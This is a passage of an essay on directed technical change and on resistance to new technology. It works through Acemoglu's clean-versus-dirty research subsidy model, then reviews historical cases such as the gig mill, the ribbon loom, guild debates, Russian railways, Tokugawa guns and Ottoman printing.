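where ε is the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs. If ε is above 1, the exponent is positive, so researchers tend to join whichever sector is already ahead. Dirty technology starts ahead. Without intervention it therefore attracts the research, its lead grows, and the economy ends in what Acemoglu and his co-authors call an environmental disaster, in which the quality of the environment falls below a critical threshold.

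A made-up example shows how a temporary subsidy can change this. Suppose α = 1/3 and ε = 2.5, which makes the exponent 1, and success is equally likely in both sectors. Clean productivity is 50, dirty productivity is 100, and a sector with all the researchers improves by 10 percent per period. Clean research is therefore half as profitable as dirty research. If the government offers a subsidy that slightly more than doubles the profit from clean research, all the researchers switch to it.

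| Periods of subsidy so far | Clean productivity | Dirty productivity | Clean profit ÷ dirty profit, without the subsidy | Research if the subsidy ends now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 0.50 | stays dirty |
| 4 | 73 | 100 | 0.73 | returns to dirty |
| 7 | 97 | 100 | 0.97 | returns to dirty |
| 8 | 107 | 100 | 1.07 | stays clean |

After eight periods the government can stop paying, because clean research is by then more profitable and its lead will keep growing. If the government stops after seven, researchers return to dirty technology and the gap grows again.

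If the government waits five periods before it acts, dirty productivity reaches 161. The subsidy must then more than triple the profit from clean research and last 13 periods instead of eight. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that delay does harm beyond the extra pollution, because a wider gap between dirty and clean productivity means a longer transition with slow growth.

A tax on the dirty input also redirects research, by making dirty machines less profitable. But the best policy in the model combines a carbon tax to cut present emissions with a research subsidy to redirect invention. A government that used only the tax for both purposes would have to set it so high that it distorted production more than necessary. If the dirty sector depends on a resource that is running out, the resource's rising price may cause a switch to clean technology without any policy.

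### When the two inputs are not close substitutes

Moving the researchers doesn't guarantee less pollution. In the example, each doubling of clean productivity after the switch eventually cuts dirty output by about 37 percent. If ε were 1.25 instead of 2.5, a long enough subsidy would still move research to the clean sector for good, but each doubling of clean productivity would eventually raise dirty output by about 12 percent. Better clean technology makes the whole economy richer, and a richer economy buys more of both inputs unless buyers are very willing to replace one with the other. Dirty output eventually falls only if ε is above 1/(1−α), which is 1.5 here. Below that, the government has to restrain dirty production permanently.

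If the inputs are complements, so that ε is below 1, the exponent in the profit ratio is negative, and research goes to whichever sector lags behind, because that sector is the bottleneck. A subsidy might push clean technology far ahead, but once it ended, even the researchers would return to dirty technology, where they would earn more. In this case only an end to long-run growth prevents the disaster. Acemoglu and his co-authors call this the "Greenpeace answer", and they name the case for permanent intervention after the economist Nicholas Stern.

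They consider close substitution the realistic case for energy, because renewable power does the same job as power from fossil fuels if people can store and transport it efficiently. The elasticity would be much lower if the clean alternative were to use less energy, for example by travelling in slower or less convenient ways.

The working-paper version of *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, by Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, also considers a world of two regions. Global coordination remains the best policy, but if clean and dirty inputs are close enough substitutes, regulation in the North alone may be enough to avoid a global environmental disaster. This runs against the usual fear of leakage, in which regulating one region moves pollution to another. The result is most plausible if the unregulated region copies its technology from the regulated one, since it would then copy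 clean machines as they became the better ones. It is less plausible for a rival with its own research laboratories, which has less need to copy.

Some of the model's optimistic results come from its assumptions. The number of researchers is fixed, so everyone who leaves dirty research takes up clean research, immediately and at no cost. The model therefore leaves out Mokyr's suggestion that people who expect opposition may stop inventing altogether. Another assumption, that clean researchers learn nothing from advances in dirty technology, makes the results more pessimistic. If they could borrow from those advances, a head start would matter less and a shorter subsidy might be enough. Economists can estimate how strongly past work in a field favours future work in the same field, and Acemoglu treats this and the elasticity as the two critical numbers in the theory.

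Inventors also need an alternative to switch to. Daron Acemoglu's *Distorted Innovation* cites his 2012 argument that markets often put too much research into one of two competing technologies. An economy that has neglected the other technology has little to fall back on if the favoured one is blocked.

### Opposing a technique in order to get another

Mokyr separates opponents like Lovins, who want a different new technique, from writers such as Ivan Illich and Chellis Glendinning, whose positions he calls technophobic. A group that wants a rival to the new technique the market would choose is trying to influence the kind of technological change, while a group that wants to keep the existing technique is trying to prevent change.

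Both groups may sign the same petition against T1, but their motives alone don't determine what happens next. If T2 is a close substitute and not far behind, the block may work like the subsidy in the clean and dirty model, and people can eventually lift it without returning to T1. If T2 is far from ready, even people who sincerely wanted it may live with T0 for a long time. Declared motives are also hard to trust, since anyone who profits from T0 can claim to be waiting for something better than T1. Money or effort spent on developing T2 would be better evidence.

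People may also accept a technique but object to how others use it. In his Nobel lecture, Acemoglu follows Mokyr in treating the Luddites, the English textile workers who attacked machinery, as skilled workers defending their incomes. But he adds that some objected to how employers used the new technology rather than to the technology itself. He and Simon Johnson develop that argument in *Power and Progress* (2023).

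### Blocking and steering in Acemoglu's work

*Power and Progress* seems to contradict much of what Acemoglu wrote with Robinson. In their work on institutions, they argue that ruling groups keep their countries poor by blocking new technology. *Power and Progress* argues that societies should influence the direction of technology rather than accept whatever their innovators and companies choose to develop. The Nobel lecture fits both claims into one diagram, the utility-technology possibilities frontier.

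The diagram plots the welfare of the rich against the welfare of the poor. The frontier is a curve showing the combinations a society can reach through its choice of technology, institutions and policies. A change can move the society along the curve, so that one group gains at the other's expense, or shift the whole curve outwards or inwards.

Rulers block a technology, and so keep society on a lower curve, because they fear they would end up worse off on a higher one. The lecture adds a result about patience to Acemoglu and Robinson's account of that fear. In an illustrative example, an elite gets 10 units of income a year if it blocks the technology. If it adopts the technology, it gets 12 a year while it holds power, but it has a 50 percent chance of losing power after the first year and getting only 5 a year from then on. The elite blocks the technology if it values next year's income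 at more than about 57 percent of this year's. Patience usually encourages investment, but here it makes the elite more likely to block, because most of the loss from adopting would come later.

Steering means choosing which new curve a society reaches. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo attribute about 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the American wage structure since 1980 to the uneven effects of automation on different groups of workers. *Power and Progress* treats that automation as the result of choices by companies and innovators, who could have put more effort into tools that made workers more productive. Excessive automation, in which machines take over tasks that people still do better, can shift the curve inwards. The lecture describes the same choice for AI.

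The two claims are consistent if the problem in both cases is that a narrow group makes the decision. Landed elites kept out railways and factories that would have benefited most people, and technology industry leaders, on this account, favoured automation partly because they saw workers as fallible and dispensable. The lecture's example of a good outcome is the United States in the early twentieth century. A few firms such as Standard Oil and Carnegie Steel dominated their industries and might have closed the economy to newcomers, as a few patrician families had done in medieval Venice. Antitrust laws and other Progressive Era reforms reduced their power. Rapid innovation continued, notably in the car industry, and workers gained bargaining power.

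The lecture's mathematics gives less support to steering than this history might suggest. Redistributing income through taxes that don't discourage work or investment is more efficient than steering technology towards the group a government wants to help, provided that the choice of technology was undistorted to begin with. The case for steering therefore depends on taxes being inadequate or on the market's choice of technology already being distorted. The diagram also does little to distinguish steering from blocking during the debate, because a group that wants to protect its income can describe a block as a better direction, and no one observes the curve that the forbidden technology would have produced.

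### Choosing a direction without knowing where it leads

Many economists would leave the choice of technology to the market, because governments have often failed at "picking winners". Acemoglu cites the science writer Matt Ridley, who argues that innovation proceeds by small cumulative steps and that governments inevitably hamper it when they try to influence its direction. Mokyr points out that costs often fall as producers gain experience. Officials in 1920 therefore could not have known, and nobody can say now, whether airships would have become safe and fast if aviation had not switched to aeroplanes between the wars, or whether steam cars could have matched petrol cars if Volkswagen and Toyota had mass-produced them. But this uncertainty also weakens the case for the market, since the technique that won may simply be the one that producers developed.

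Acemoglu replies that governments can correct prices without choosing designs. He agrees that competing firms and scientists are best placed to experiment, and he doesn't claim that officials can judge which sectors are most promising. But he argues that known distortions push research in predictable directions. Fossil-fuel technology attracts too much research when nobody pays for the damage from carbon. Products with high markups, meaning prices far above the cost of production, also attract too much. His example is the melanoma drug Yervoy, which cost $120,000 for four doses and extended life by about four months. He argues that such treatments draw research away from prevention. A government that can measure the damage or the markup can tax or subsidise accordingly, and leave firms to find out which clean engines or preventive medicines work.

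This answers the objection well for carbon emissions, where the harm is measurable and alternatives exist. It works less well when the same research has both good and bad uses. Acemoglu himself notes that the chemistry of Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch made possible both synthetic fertiliser, which greatly increased crop yields, and the large-scale production of explosives that killed millions. A tax on the research would have reduced both, so a government could have limited the explosives without also limiting the fertiliser only by regulating how the chemistry was used.

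The reply also covers only part of what *Power and Progress* proposes. Besides externalities and markups, *Distorted Innovation* lists other reasons why research may go in the wrong direction, including fashions among researchers and failures to coordinate on a better approach. Acemoglu leaves these out of his calculations, partly because it is hard to judge objectively whether enthusiasm for a subject is a fad. Yet the book puts great weight on a distortion of this kind, the "vision" of the technology industry. Its case against excessive automation has a more measurable part, the gap between the wage a firm pays and what a worker's labour costs society, but even there he describes his estimates in *Distorted Innovation* as rough.

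Officials need to know more to run a temporary policy like the one in the clean and dirty model than to run a carbon tax. They have to know which technology does the harm, whether the other is a close enough substitute, and how long to keep paying. If they subsidize the wrong technology until it takes the lead, researchers will keep working on it after the subsidy ends, for the same reason they would have kept working on the right one.

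## Case histories of guilds, workers and machines that moved

In theory, a blocked machine might move elsewhere, or its inventors might turn to something else. To find out whether this happened, historians have to follow particular machines and ask who blocked them, for how long, and whether people in other places would have used them less without the block. The last question is usually the hardest, because a machine that failed in one town and succeeded in another may have succeeded for reasons unrelated to the first town.

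### The gig mill

English law banned the gig mill from 1551 to 1809. The machine raised the nap of woollen cloth with teasels set on a turning cylinder, a job that skilled finishers otherwise did by hand. Mokyr calls the ban a classic example of successful resistance. The authorities enforced it for more than two centuries, until the last decades of the eighteenth century, when the government was losing patience with such old laws. The repeal followed intense lobbying by both sides.

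It is less certain that the ban also moved the industry. The ban applied throughout England, so it can't by itself explain why one region did better than another, but the strength of local resistance varied. Mokyr's account of decline in the western counties, where workers were well organised, draws on the historian Adrian Randall, who connected machine-breaking there with food riots, which had given workers practice in acting together.

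The usual comparison is with Yorkshire, which had other advantages. *The Economics of Guilds* (Ogilvie 2014) reports that Yorkshire's West Riding built the most successful worsted industry in Europe in the eighteenth century by selling cheap cloth, free of guild controls on quality or price. Worsted is a smooth cloth that needs no raised nap, so the gig mill can't have contributed much to that part of Yorkshire's success. In the west, the industry's decline may also have caused the resistance to the machine, since workers in a shrinking industry have fewer other jobs to go to and more reason to fight a machine. The gig mill is good evidence that blocking a technology can delay it for a long time, but only suggestive evidence of relocation.

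Other countries were not necessarily more welcoming. When artisans in Languedoc, in southern France, devised machinery similar to the gig mill in 1728, state cloth inspectors destroyed it. Epstein (1998), in *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe*, adds that in 1732 the inspectors opposed a device remarkably like the flying shuttle, which appeared in England a year later. Epstein reports no link between the two devices, so the case does not show that suppression drove a French invention across the Channel. Two people may have had the same idea at about the same time.

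### The ribbon loom

A weaver could make only one ribbon at a time on an ordinary loom, but the ribbon loom, also called the engine loom or Dutch loom, eventually let one person make as many as sixteen at once. Ribbon weavers in many countries opposed it. In the best-known legend about the loom, Danzig's town council has the inventor secretly strangled or drowned, but Epstein records only that Danzig repressed the loom around 1579, that someone patented it in Holland in 1604, and that it reached London around 1614. These dates don't show that the loom travelled from Danzig to Holland, because someone in Holland may have invented it again during the intervening 25 years.

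In London, wholesalers and master weavers introduced looms up to eight times as productive as the traditional ones, despite fierce opposition from the small masters and journeymen of the Weavers' Company.

The loom's best-documented move was to Basel. According to Burghartz's *Aufbruch in den Kapitalismus*, a history of the city between 1670 and 1810, the Dutch authorities severely restricted the loom's use and banned its export. In early 1667 Emanuel Hoffmann, who had been staying with relatives in Amsterdam, smuggled one home to Basel from Haarlem and persuaded the city council to allow it. By 1670 the city had 22 of the new looms at work.

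That year the city's guild weavers complained. They feared the competition, and also that the Holy Roman Empire would ban Basel ribbons, which had a reputation there for poor quality. The council sided with the merchants, partly because they had proposed a new export tax on the ribbons. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's argument that a government sure of its power would rather tax a new technology than block it.

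In the 1680s Basel became the leading supplier of silk ribbons in the Empire. The emperor banned the sale of goods made on the ribbon loom, which caused new conflicts in Basel in 1685, and in 1719 the trimmings makers of Augsburg had the ban renewed. Basel's board of merchants warned that several thousand people would starve. Diplomacy in Vienna achieved little, but the city later reached a fairly cheap settlement in Frankfurt that secured its access to the trade fair there. Ogilvie notes that most European states blocked imports of cheap ribbons made on the loom in Basel or the Netherlands. Basel's export industries nevertheless grew faster in the eighteenth century than ever before.

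According to the Historisches Museum Basel, however, Hoffmann was a wool weaver from Haarlem who designed the loom, and Basel's weavers reconstructed it around 1670. Burghartz's version is more detailed and fits the other dates better, since the loom was known in Holland decades before Hoffmann was born. In both versions the technique came from Holland.

The loom clearly spread despite bans, but there is much less evidence that the bans caused it to spread. The Dutch export ban was meant to keep the loom from leaving, and Hoffmann would have had good reason to bring it to Basel even if Dutch weavers had been free to use it. The Dutch limits on its use may have helped Basel later by holding back competitors. But Basel also had immigrants with capital and trading connections, cheap labour in the surrounding villages, and merchants looking for a new business because French expansion was disrupting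 their trade in Paris fashions.

In the late sixteenth century, Basel's clergy and guilds frustrated Protestant immigrants' plans to set up silk works with as many as 2,000 workers. The evidence of relocation is more direct for dyeing, where the silk dyers' guild kept its monopoly long after the ribbon weavers had lost their fight. In the early eighteenth century, ribbon manufacturers complained that local dyers could not produce fashionable colours such as *ponceau*, a deep red, in good quality. They said they had to send much of their fashionable yarn to Zurich, Bern, northern Italy and even Holland for dyeing.

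The manufacturers wanted permission to dye the yarn themselves, so they may have exaggerated. But they gave the obstacle as their reason for sending the work away, which is better evidence than timing alone. The council let some firms dye certain colours, but in 1745 it banned manufacturers from dyeing at all. The dyers then seem to have adapted to the manufacturers' needs, and no further complaints survive from the second half of the century.

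### French inventions that flourished in America

In the years around the French Revolution, Honoré Blanc tried to make muskets from interchangeable parts. Armourers, whose skill lay in fitting parts individually, resisted. In 1789 a crowd of artisans in Saint-Étienne destroyed the workshop of Jacques Sauvade, a hardware manufacturer who had shown interest in mass-producing flatware by machine. Mokyr suggests that these and similar events are "possibly" why manufacture with interchangeable parts later became known as the American System.

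He is right to be cautious. By his own account, French policy moved from weak conservatism before the Revolution to aggressive support for new technology under Napoleon. If the armourers had been the main obstacle, Blanc's method should have had a second chance then.

Americans also had their own reasons to want the technology. Joseph Whitworth, an English engineer who reported on American manufacturing in 1854, thought that British workers were more hostile to new technology than American ones because they were more skilled, better organised and less mobile. This agrees with Habakkuk's argument that a shortage of skilled labour shaped American machinery. A country with few armourers gains more from a musket that needs fewer of them, and it has fewer people to object. Resistance in France may have slowed progress there without speeding it up in America, in which case there was no leakage,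 even though France lost its lead.

Thimonnier's chain-stitch sewing machine met opposition about fifty years after Blanc's work, and the evidence that it moved elsewhere is even weaker. Mokyr gives only a sequence of events, which would have been the same if American inventors had never heard of Thimonnier. Showing relocation would require evidence that the Americans used his design, or that they did better because French producers were absent from the market.

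### Blocks with no known relocation

Some blocked techniques have no record of moving elsewhere. One example is the Nuremberg lathe of 1561, which had a slide rest to hold the cutting tool steady in place of the turner's hand. The guild of red-metal turners got the city council to ban its sale outside the craft, and the council later threatened anyone who sold it with prison. The turners apparently objected less to the lathe than to outsiders having it, so the case is closer to an enforced trade secret than to a ban. Mokyr doesn't report how long the secrecy lasted or whether anyone broke it.

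In 1772 the guild of master printers in Basel took legal action to stop Wilhelm Haas from building a heavier printing press with metal parts. The same city had let in the ribbon loom a century earlier. Mokyr uses the case to illustrate his broader claim that printers' guilds froze printing technology until the Industrial Revolution. He contrasts them with the scribes' guilds, which fought the printing press in the 1460s and soon lost, because printing was so useful and scribes could presumably find work as clerks.

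The Haas lawsuit shows that a guild could stop one press in 1772, but it can't establish that guilds in most towns would have done the same, or that guilds were the reason presses had changed so little over the previous three centuries. If most printers' guilds would have stopped Haas, he had nowhere nearby to take his press, and the lack of any known relocation would be a sign of how widespread the resistance was.

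For much of the eighteenth century, journeymen's associations in French papermaking used sabotage and arson to impede the Hollander, a machine that beat rags into pulp. As its name suggests, the machine was already in use in the Netherlands, so their opposition could delay its adoption in France but could not drive a French invention abroad.

### Bombay's cotton mills

In Bombay's cotton mills in the 1920s and 1930s, the resistance came from trade unions rather than guilds. Mokyr, following the historian Morris D. Morris, holds that the city lost much of its market because the unions opposed changes in both management and machinery. There is little doubt that production continued elsewhere, but it is uncertain whether the unions were the reason.

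A region's market share can fall without its output falling. If mills elsewhere were growing faster because they had lower wages or closer customers, Bombay's share would have shrunk even if its workers had cooperated fully. To separate these explanations, a historian would need to know whether the mills that gained share had installed the equipment that Bombay's workers refused, and Mokyr gives no figures on this.

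Susan Wolcott's comparison of the Indian industry with Japan's between 1920 and 1938 suggests that resistance was common in other Indian cities. If it was, any work it displaced is more likely to have gone abroad.

### Did guilds hold back innovation?

Guilds appear in many of these stories as enemies of new machines. The economic historians Epstein and Ogilvie disagree about whether this portrayal is fair.

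Epstein argues that the main purpose of craft guilds was training. A master who takes on an apprentice bears much of the cost early, while the apprentice is still clumsy, and recovers it later, when the apprentice is skilled but still low-paid. If apprentices can leave as soon as they are useful, masters have little reason to teach them. Guilds enforced apprenticeship contracts and protected apprentices from masters who cheated them.

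In his account, innovation was mostly a by-product. Apprenticeship rules were easiest to enforce if workshops were close together, and neighbouring craftsmen picked up one another's improvements. Journeymen travelled in search of work and took techniques with them. In 1742, fewer than a quarter of Vienna's more than 4,000 master artisans had been born in the city. Rival states recruited skilled people too. In the 1630s a glassmaker from Murano, the centre of Venetian glassmaking, moved to England for five to ten times what he had earned at home. Guilds could also help an inventor profit from a new technique by keeping it secret.

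Epstein cites an estimate that labour productivity in high-quality woollen cloth, a guild-controlled industry, rose by about 240 percent between the late thirteenth century and the seventeenth. That is roughly a third of a percent a year, slow by modern standards but not stagnation.

Epstein also thinks that historians have misread some of the opposition. In the late thirteenth century, makers of fine cloth widely refused to use the fulling mill, which pounds cloth to thicken it, because the early mills damaged better fabrics. Opposition faded once the mills were improved. In other cases the pressure came from outside the guild, as in seventeenth-century Lyon, where Italian merchants who imported finished silk opposed a new silk loom. Guilds were also divided, with richer masters more likely to favour machines than poorer ones. Many guilds had limited control over their trades, and in 1736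 only 32 percent of Vienna's more than 10,000 master artisans belonged to one. Epstein concludes that a guild could delay an innovation locally but could rarely stop it, because another guild was likely to adopt what the first had refused.

Ogilvie accepts that guild members invented things, which she argues is unsurprising because most specialised craftsmen belonged to guilds. She compares this record with what would have happened without guilds, and thinks there would have been more innovation. She sees guilds as cartels that shared their profits with the political authorities in return for protection.

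Her evidence on training damages Epstein's case. In the ribbon-makers' guild of Rouen, less than a tenth of masters had entered through a guild apprenticeship. More than half were masters' sons who had not served one, and a third had bought special privileges. Women, Jews and others whom guilds excluded learned the same crafts well enough for guild members to fear their competition. Techniques could also spread without guild rules. German and Austrian guilds often required journeymen to move from town to town, while England and the Low Countries had no such requirement and were more innovative.

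Ogilvie then compares places with strong and weak guilds. In Normandy in 1782, small enclaves without guilds held 85 percent of cotton manufacturing and all of the woollen, paper, glass and several other industries. Leiden, which limited or banned textile guilds, introduced hundreds of new fabrics between 1580 and 1797. English textile machinery entered German-speaking Europe first through Saxony, where rulers had weakened the guilds, and the Rhineland, where an entrepreneur who met guild opposition could get a factory permit from a neighbouring state. Austria, Württemberg, Bavaria and Silesia kept powerful guilds and adopted new techniques later.

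These comparisons are much broader than any single case, but places without guilds may have differed in other ways. Mokyr (2020), in *Creative Destruction or Destructive Creation?*, argues that workers and vested interests resisted innovation almost everywhere in Europe, and that Britain stood out because its government generally supported the industrialists, by force if necessary. Weak guilds could then reflect a government that would not enforce their rules. Hard times can also make guilds more restrictive. Epstein notes that most Dutch guilds formed during an economic boom, and that the guilds turned systematically to restrictions only after the economy had begun to stagnate in the mid-seventeenth century.

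In *Craft Guilds and Technological Change*, a study of the ribbon loom, Pfister (2008) argues that governments in most of continental Europe abolished guilds for political reasons, so the disappearance of guilds at about the time industry arrived does not show how individual guilds behaved. He finds that guilds opposed new techniques in some circumstances but also trained people whose skills helped the loom spread, even where members resisted it.

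His study appeared in *Guilds, Innovation, and the European Economy, 1400-1800* (Epstein and Prak, eds., 2008), which also contains Francesca Trivellato's work on Venice. Silk and glass both had guilds there but fared differently. The number of silk looms fell from at least 2,600 in the 1690s to fewer than 1,000 by the 1770s. Over roughly the same period, the number of master glassblowers on Murano rose from about 165 to more than 250, though many of them had no work.

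Mokyr takes a middle position. He thinks guilds could both train people well and oppose new methods, and that many began as useful associations and became conservative over time. That seems reasonable. Epstein's argument has a difficulty, since it needs guilds to be strong enough to protect an inventor's secret but too weak to stop an invention they dislike. Ogilvie has the better evidence on the overall effect of guilds.

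Ogilvie's evidence on relocation, though, supports Epstein's view that guilds could seldom stop a technique. If almost all of Normandy's industry could operate in guild-free enclaves, guild rules had moved much of it a short distance, or at least had failed to prevent it from growing nearby. Ogilvie points out that the rules still harmed producers, pushing some into a black market, where costs and risks were higher, and keeping others out entirely.

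### Techniques that left no story

Historians studied the gig mill, the ribbon loom, interchangeable parts and the sewing machine because these techniques succeeded somewhere, and in tracing their origins found the guilds or crowds that had obstructed them. This selection bias can greatly inflate the apparent rate of relocation. Suppose guilds and workers blocked 100 useful techniques, of which 60 reappeared elsewhere and 40 died out. If historians know about all 60 that reappeared but only two of the 40 that died out, the relocation rate will appear to be 60 out of 62, or about 97 percent, instead of 60 percent.

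Craft techniques were especially likely to disappear without a record. Epstein observes that most guild secrets entered the records only after someone had illicitly taken them elsewhere, and that small improvements usually have no known inventor. A technique that stayed in one workshop until its owner died would probably have left no record.

The records also contain inventions that would never have worked. In 1421 Florence granted the architect Filippo Brunelleschi a patent for a ship meant to carry heavy loads to the city more cheaply, but it never delivered a load. If a boatmen's guild had stopped him from building it, the ship might now be listed as a suppressed breakthrough. Mokyr repeats a story, nearly two thousand years old, that the Roman emperor Tiberius, who had an interest in glassmaking, had the inventor of unbreakable glass strangled. Nobody knows whether the glass was really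 unbreakable.

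## Case histories of prohibitions by states

A guild's power usually ended at the edge of its town or province, so a machine that one town refused could be used in the next. A state could keep a technology out of a whole empire and sometimes control what crossed its borders as well. The best-known cases are railways in Russia and Austria, guns in Japan, Arabic printing in the Ottoman Empire, and motor vehicles in Britain. Historians often disagree about whether states blocked a technology at all, whereas the hard question with guilds was usually where a blocked machine went.

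### Railways in Russia and Austria

In 1850, 25 years after the first public steam railway opened in England, the United States had 14,518 km of track, Britain 9,797 km, the German states 5,856 km, the Habsburg empire 1,357 km and Russia 501 km. In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) blame the slow building in the Habsburg empire and Russia on their rulers and landowners, who expected railways and factories to weaken their hold on power. Acemoglu and Robinson later named this fear the political replacement effect.

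Much of the evidence comes from what rulers and ministers said. Emperor Francis I, who reigned in Vienna until 1835, turned down plans for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". Since the 1790s his officials had also opposed large factories, because they thought an industrial working class would carry revolutionary ideas. In Russia, Nicholas I came to the throne in 1825 amid a failed uprising by army officers. His finance minister, Count Kankrin, rejected proposals for railways, saying they encouraged "frequent and useless travel" and fed the restlessness of the age. Russian ministers needed the tsar's agreement to make policy, so a sceptical court could hold up a railway anywhere in the empire.

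Russia changed its policy after it lost the Crimean War in 1856. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the defeat convinced the new tsar, Alexander II, that technological backwardness left the country open to attack. He began a large railway-building programme, freed the serfs and introduced a western legal system. By 1870 Russia had more than 10,000 km of track. The revolution of 1848 had a similar effect in Austria, where the government then freed the peasants and began to promote industry vigorously.

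The historian Richard Haywood, who wrote two books on Russia's first railways, took a very different view of Nicholas. According to J. N. Westwood's review of *The Beginnings of Railway Development in Russia*, the opponents of railways had respectable arguments. Russia had an unusually harsh climate, a canal system that other countries envied, and little private capital, while supporters could offer only forecasts. In this account, Nicholas was imaginative enough to believe the forecasts, and the railways got started because he was an autocrat who could overrule the pessimists. In his later book, *Russia Enters the Railway Age*, Haywood argues that Russia under Nicholas was more open to modernisation than people have assumed, according to a 2025 review by The Worthy House.

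The order of events suggests reluctance more than prohibition. Franz von Gerstner, an Austrian engineer, wanted to build a whole network, but in 1836 he persuaded Nicholas to authorise only a 23 km demonstration line from St Petersburg to the summer palace at Tsarskoe Selo. It opened in 1837 and carried 726,000 passengers in its first year but little freight, according to Shirres (2015, *History of Russian Railways*). The government rejected several proposals for a line between St Petersburg and Moscow in the late 1830s, then approved one in 1842. The full line, about 640 km long, opened in 1851.

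Acemoglu and Robinson's working paper wrongly states that Russia built only one railway line under Nicholas, when two lines date from his reign. Their choice of 1850 also makes Russia look worse than a slightly later year would, because the country had about twice as much track once the Moscow line opened. Even then, it had roughly a tenth of what Britain had in 1850.

Cost may explain much of the reluctance. Kolpakov, in *Polemics of the 1830-1840s on Railway Transport Role*, finds that opponents in the political elite objected to the size of the investment and doubted that railways were efficient. Kankrin argued the same, and *The Beginnings of Railways in Russia* quotes Westwood's judgement that he thought the people would gain more if the capital went into agriculture. It is hard to know which of his objections he cared about most. He may have feared unrest but preferred to talk about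 money, or he may have wanted to save money and warned of unrest because that was likely to persuade a tsar who had begun his reign by putting down a revolt.

Russia's change of policy after the Crimean War doesn't show why its rulers had held back on railways before it. Rulers who feared revolution might have decided that foreign armies were the greater danger, but the war would also have changed the minds of rulers who had simply doubted that railways were worth the money, because Russia had to supply an army on the Black Sea without a single railway south of Moscow.

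The evidence that Austria's block on steam railways outlived Francis is poor, though his refusal of steam probably delayed the empire's railways by some years. Acemoglu and Robinson hold that the government kept to his policies after he died, until the revolution of 1848. But the empire had 1,357 km of track by 1850, most of which it could not have built in two years, and the state had begun to build main lines itself in the early 1840s. Even Francis had allowed a long horse-drawn railway, which Gerstner began in the 1820s. David Good, in *The Economic Rise of the Habsburg Empire* (1984), describes gradual growth over a long period, with no sudden start after 1848.

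Prussia is also a problem for the theory. Acemoglu and Robinson quote a historian who found the Prussian authorities "notably suspicious of the railways at the outset", but by 1850 the German states together had more than ten times as much track as Russia. One possible reason is that Germany was divided into dozens of states, and a government that refused a line risked losing it to a neighbour. The tsar and the Austrian emperor faced no such competition within their own empires.

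Russia's delay in building railways, however large, probably did not shift construction to other countries. Britain and the United States built railways to carry their own goods and passengers, and they would have built about as many if Russia had built an extensive network.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543. Japanese smiths soon copied them, and by the end of the century the country's warring lords were using them in very large numbers. Noel Perrin, a professor of English, described what followed in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). After the Tokugawa family united the country in the early seventeenth century, its government, the shogunate, concentrated gunmaking in a few places, required official approval for orders, and ordered fewer and fewer guns itself. Some gunsmiths went back to making swords. Perrin thought the samurai, the warrior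 class, welcomed the decline of guns because a gun let a barely trained peasant kill an expert swordsman. He wrote with nuclear weapons in mind and took Japan as proof that a society can give up a weapon it has mastered.

Mokyr accepts the main claim. He writes that the government eliminated the production and use of muskets because it wanted a monopoly on violence. He considers this the most obvious case of a society rejecting a technology after seeing what it did, which he thinks is rare.

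The shogunate controlled who could have a gun and for what purpose, but later research shows that the Japanese kept a great many guns. In *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), the historian David Howell describes them as ordinary farm equipment, which villagers used to kill or frighten off the boar and deer that ate their crops. In the 1680s the shogunate surveyed the guns in villages, confiscated some and licensed others to hunters and farmers. In some places farmers had more guns than the samurai did. The shogunate kept its own guns, lords kept guns in their armouries, and schools of gunnery went on teaching.

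Production of military guns fell, but peace alone could explain much of that. After the shogunate put down a large rebellion in 1638, Japan had more than two centuries with very little fighting, so its armies didn't need many new weapons. The right comparison is therefore with a peaceful Japan without gun controls, which might also have made few guns.

Any effect of Japan's controls on gunmakers is more likely to show in the design of guns. Most European armies had replaced the matchlock with the flintlock by about 1700, while Japanese soldiers still relied mainly on matchlocks in the 1840s. The controls and strict limits on foreign trade left few people with a reason or an opportunity to improve the old design. But nobody can separate the effect of the controls from the effect of having no enemy to fight.

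Isolation made the policy safe for the shogunate. Its main threat came from the great lords, who had armies of their own, so controls on weapons protected it at home and did little to expose it to attack from abroad. That changed in 1853, when an American fleet arrived in Tokyo Bay. Acemoglu and Robinson describe the rapid industrialisation that followed as a deliberate defence against western powers, begun even before the Meiji Restoration of 1868 replaced the shogunate. By then Japan had to buy its modern weapons, and learn how to make them, from other countries. Those countries had improved their guns to fight one another, so Japan's restraint had no effect on the improvement.

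### Printing in Arabic script

Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable type in Germany by about 1450. The Ottoman sultan did not authorise a press for Turkish books, which then used Arabic script, until 1727, when he allowed Ibrahim Müteferrika to open one in Istanbul. If a ban explains this gap, it was one of the longest successful bans on a technology in history.

*The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (2012), by Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin, explains why a sultan might have wanted to ban printing. A ruler can collect taxes more cheaply if people believe he has a right to rule. Ottoman sultans depended on religious authorities to spread that belief, and those authorities owed much of their standing to their control over how knowledge was passed on. Mass printing would have weakened them and so reduced the sultan's revenue. Guns did not threaten the religious authorities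 in this way, and the Ottomans adopted them quickly. In Europe, the Church had lost much of its role in legitimising kings before Gutenberg was born, so kings had less reason to stop printing, and the Church could not have stopped it alone. The paper argues that the sultans allowed printing in Turkish once they had found other sources of legitimacy.

Ottoman sultans had reason to keep religious leaders on their side. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that the empire's chief judge could depose a sultan for breaking religious law. Selim III tried to reform the army and the tax system, and in 1807 his opponents removed him with the support of a religious ruling.

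The evidence that any Ottoman sultan banned printing is very weak. Historians long repeated that Bayezid II forbade it in the 1480s and that Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. Kathryn Schwartz, in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), found that nobody had produced either decree. The story's early sources include André Thevet, a French writer who published his version in 1584, about a century after the first supposed ban. Schwartz argues that historians assumed every society wanted the printing press, so they accepted a ban as the natural explanation for its absence.

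Other facts count against a general prohibition. Jewish refugees from Spain were printing Hebrew books in Istanbul by the 1490s, and Armenian and Greek printers followed. In 1588 Murad III ordered his officials to let European merchants sell Arabic-script books printed abroad. Christians in Aleppo, then an Ottoman city, printed in Arabic from 1706.

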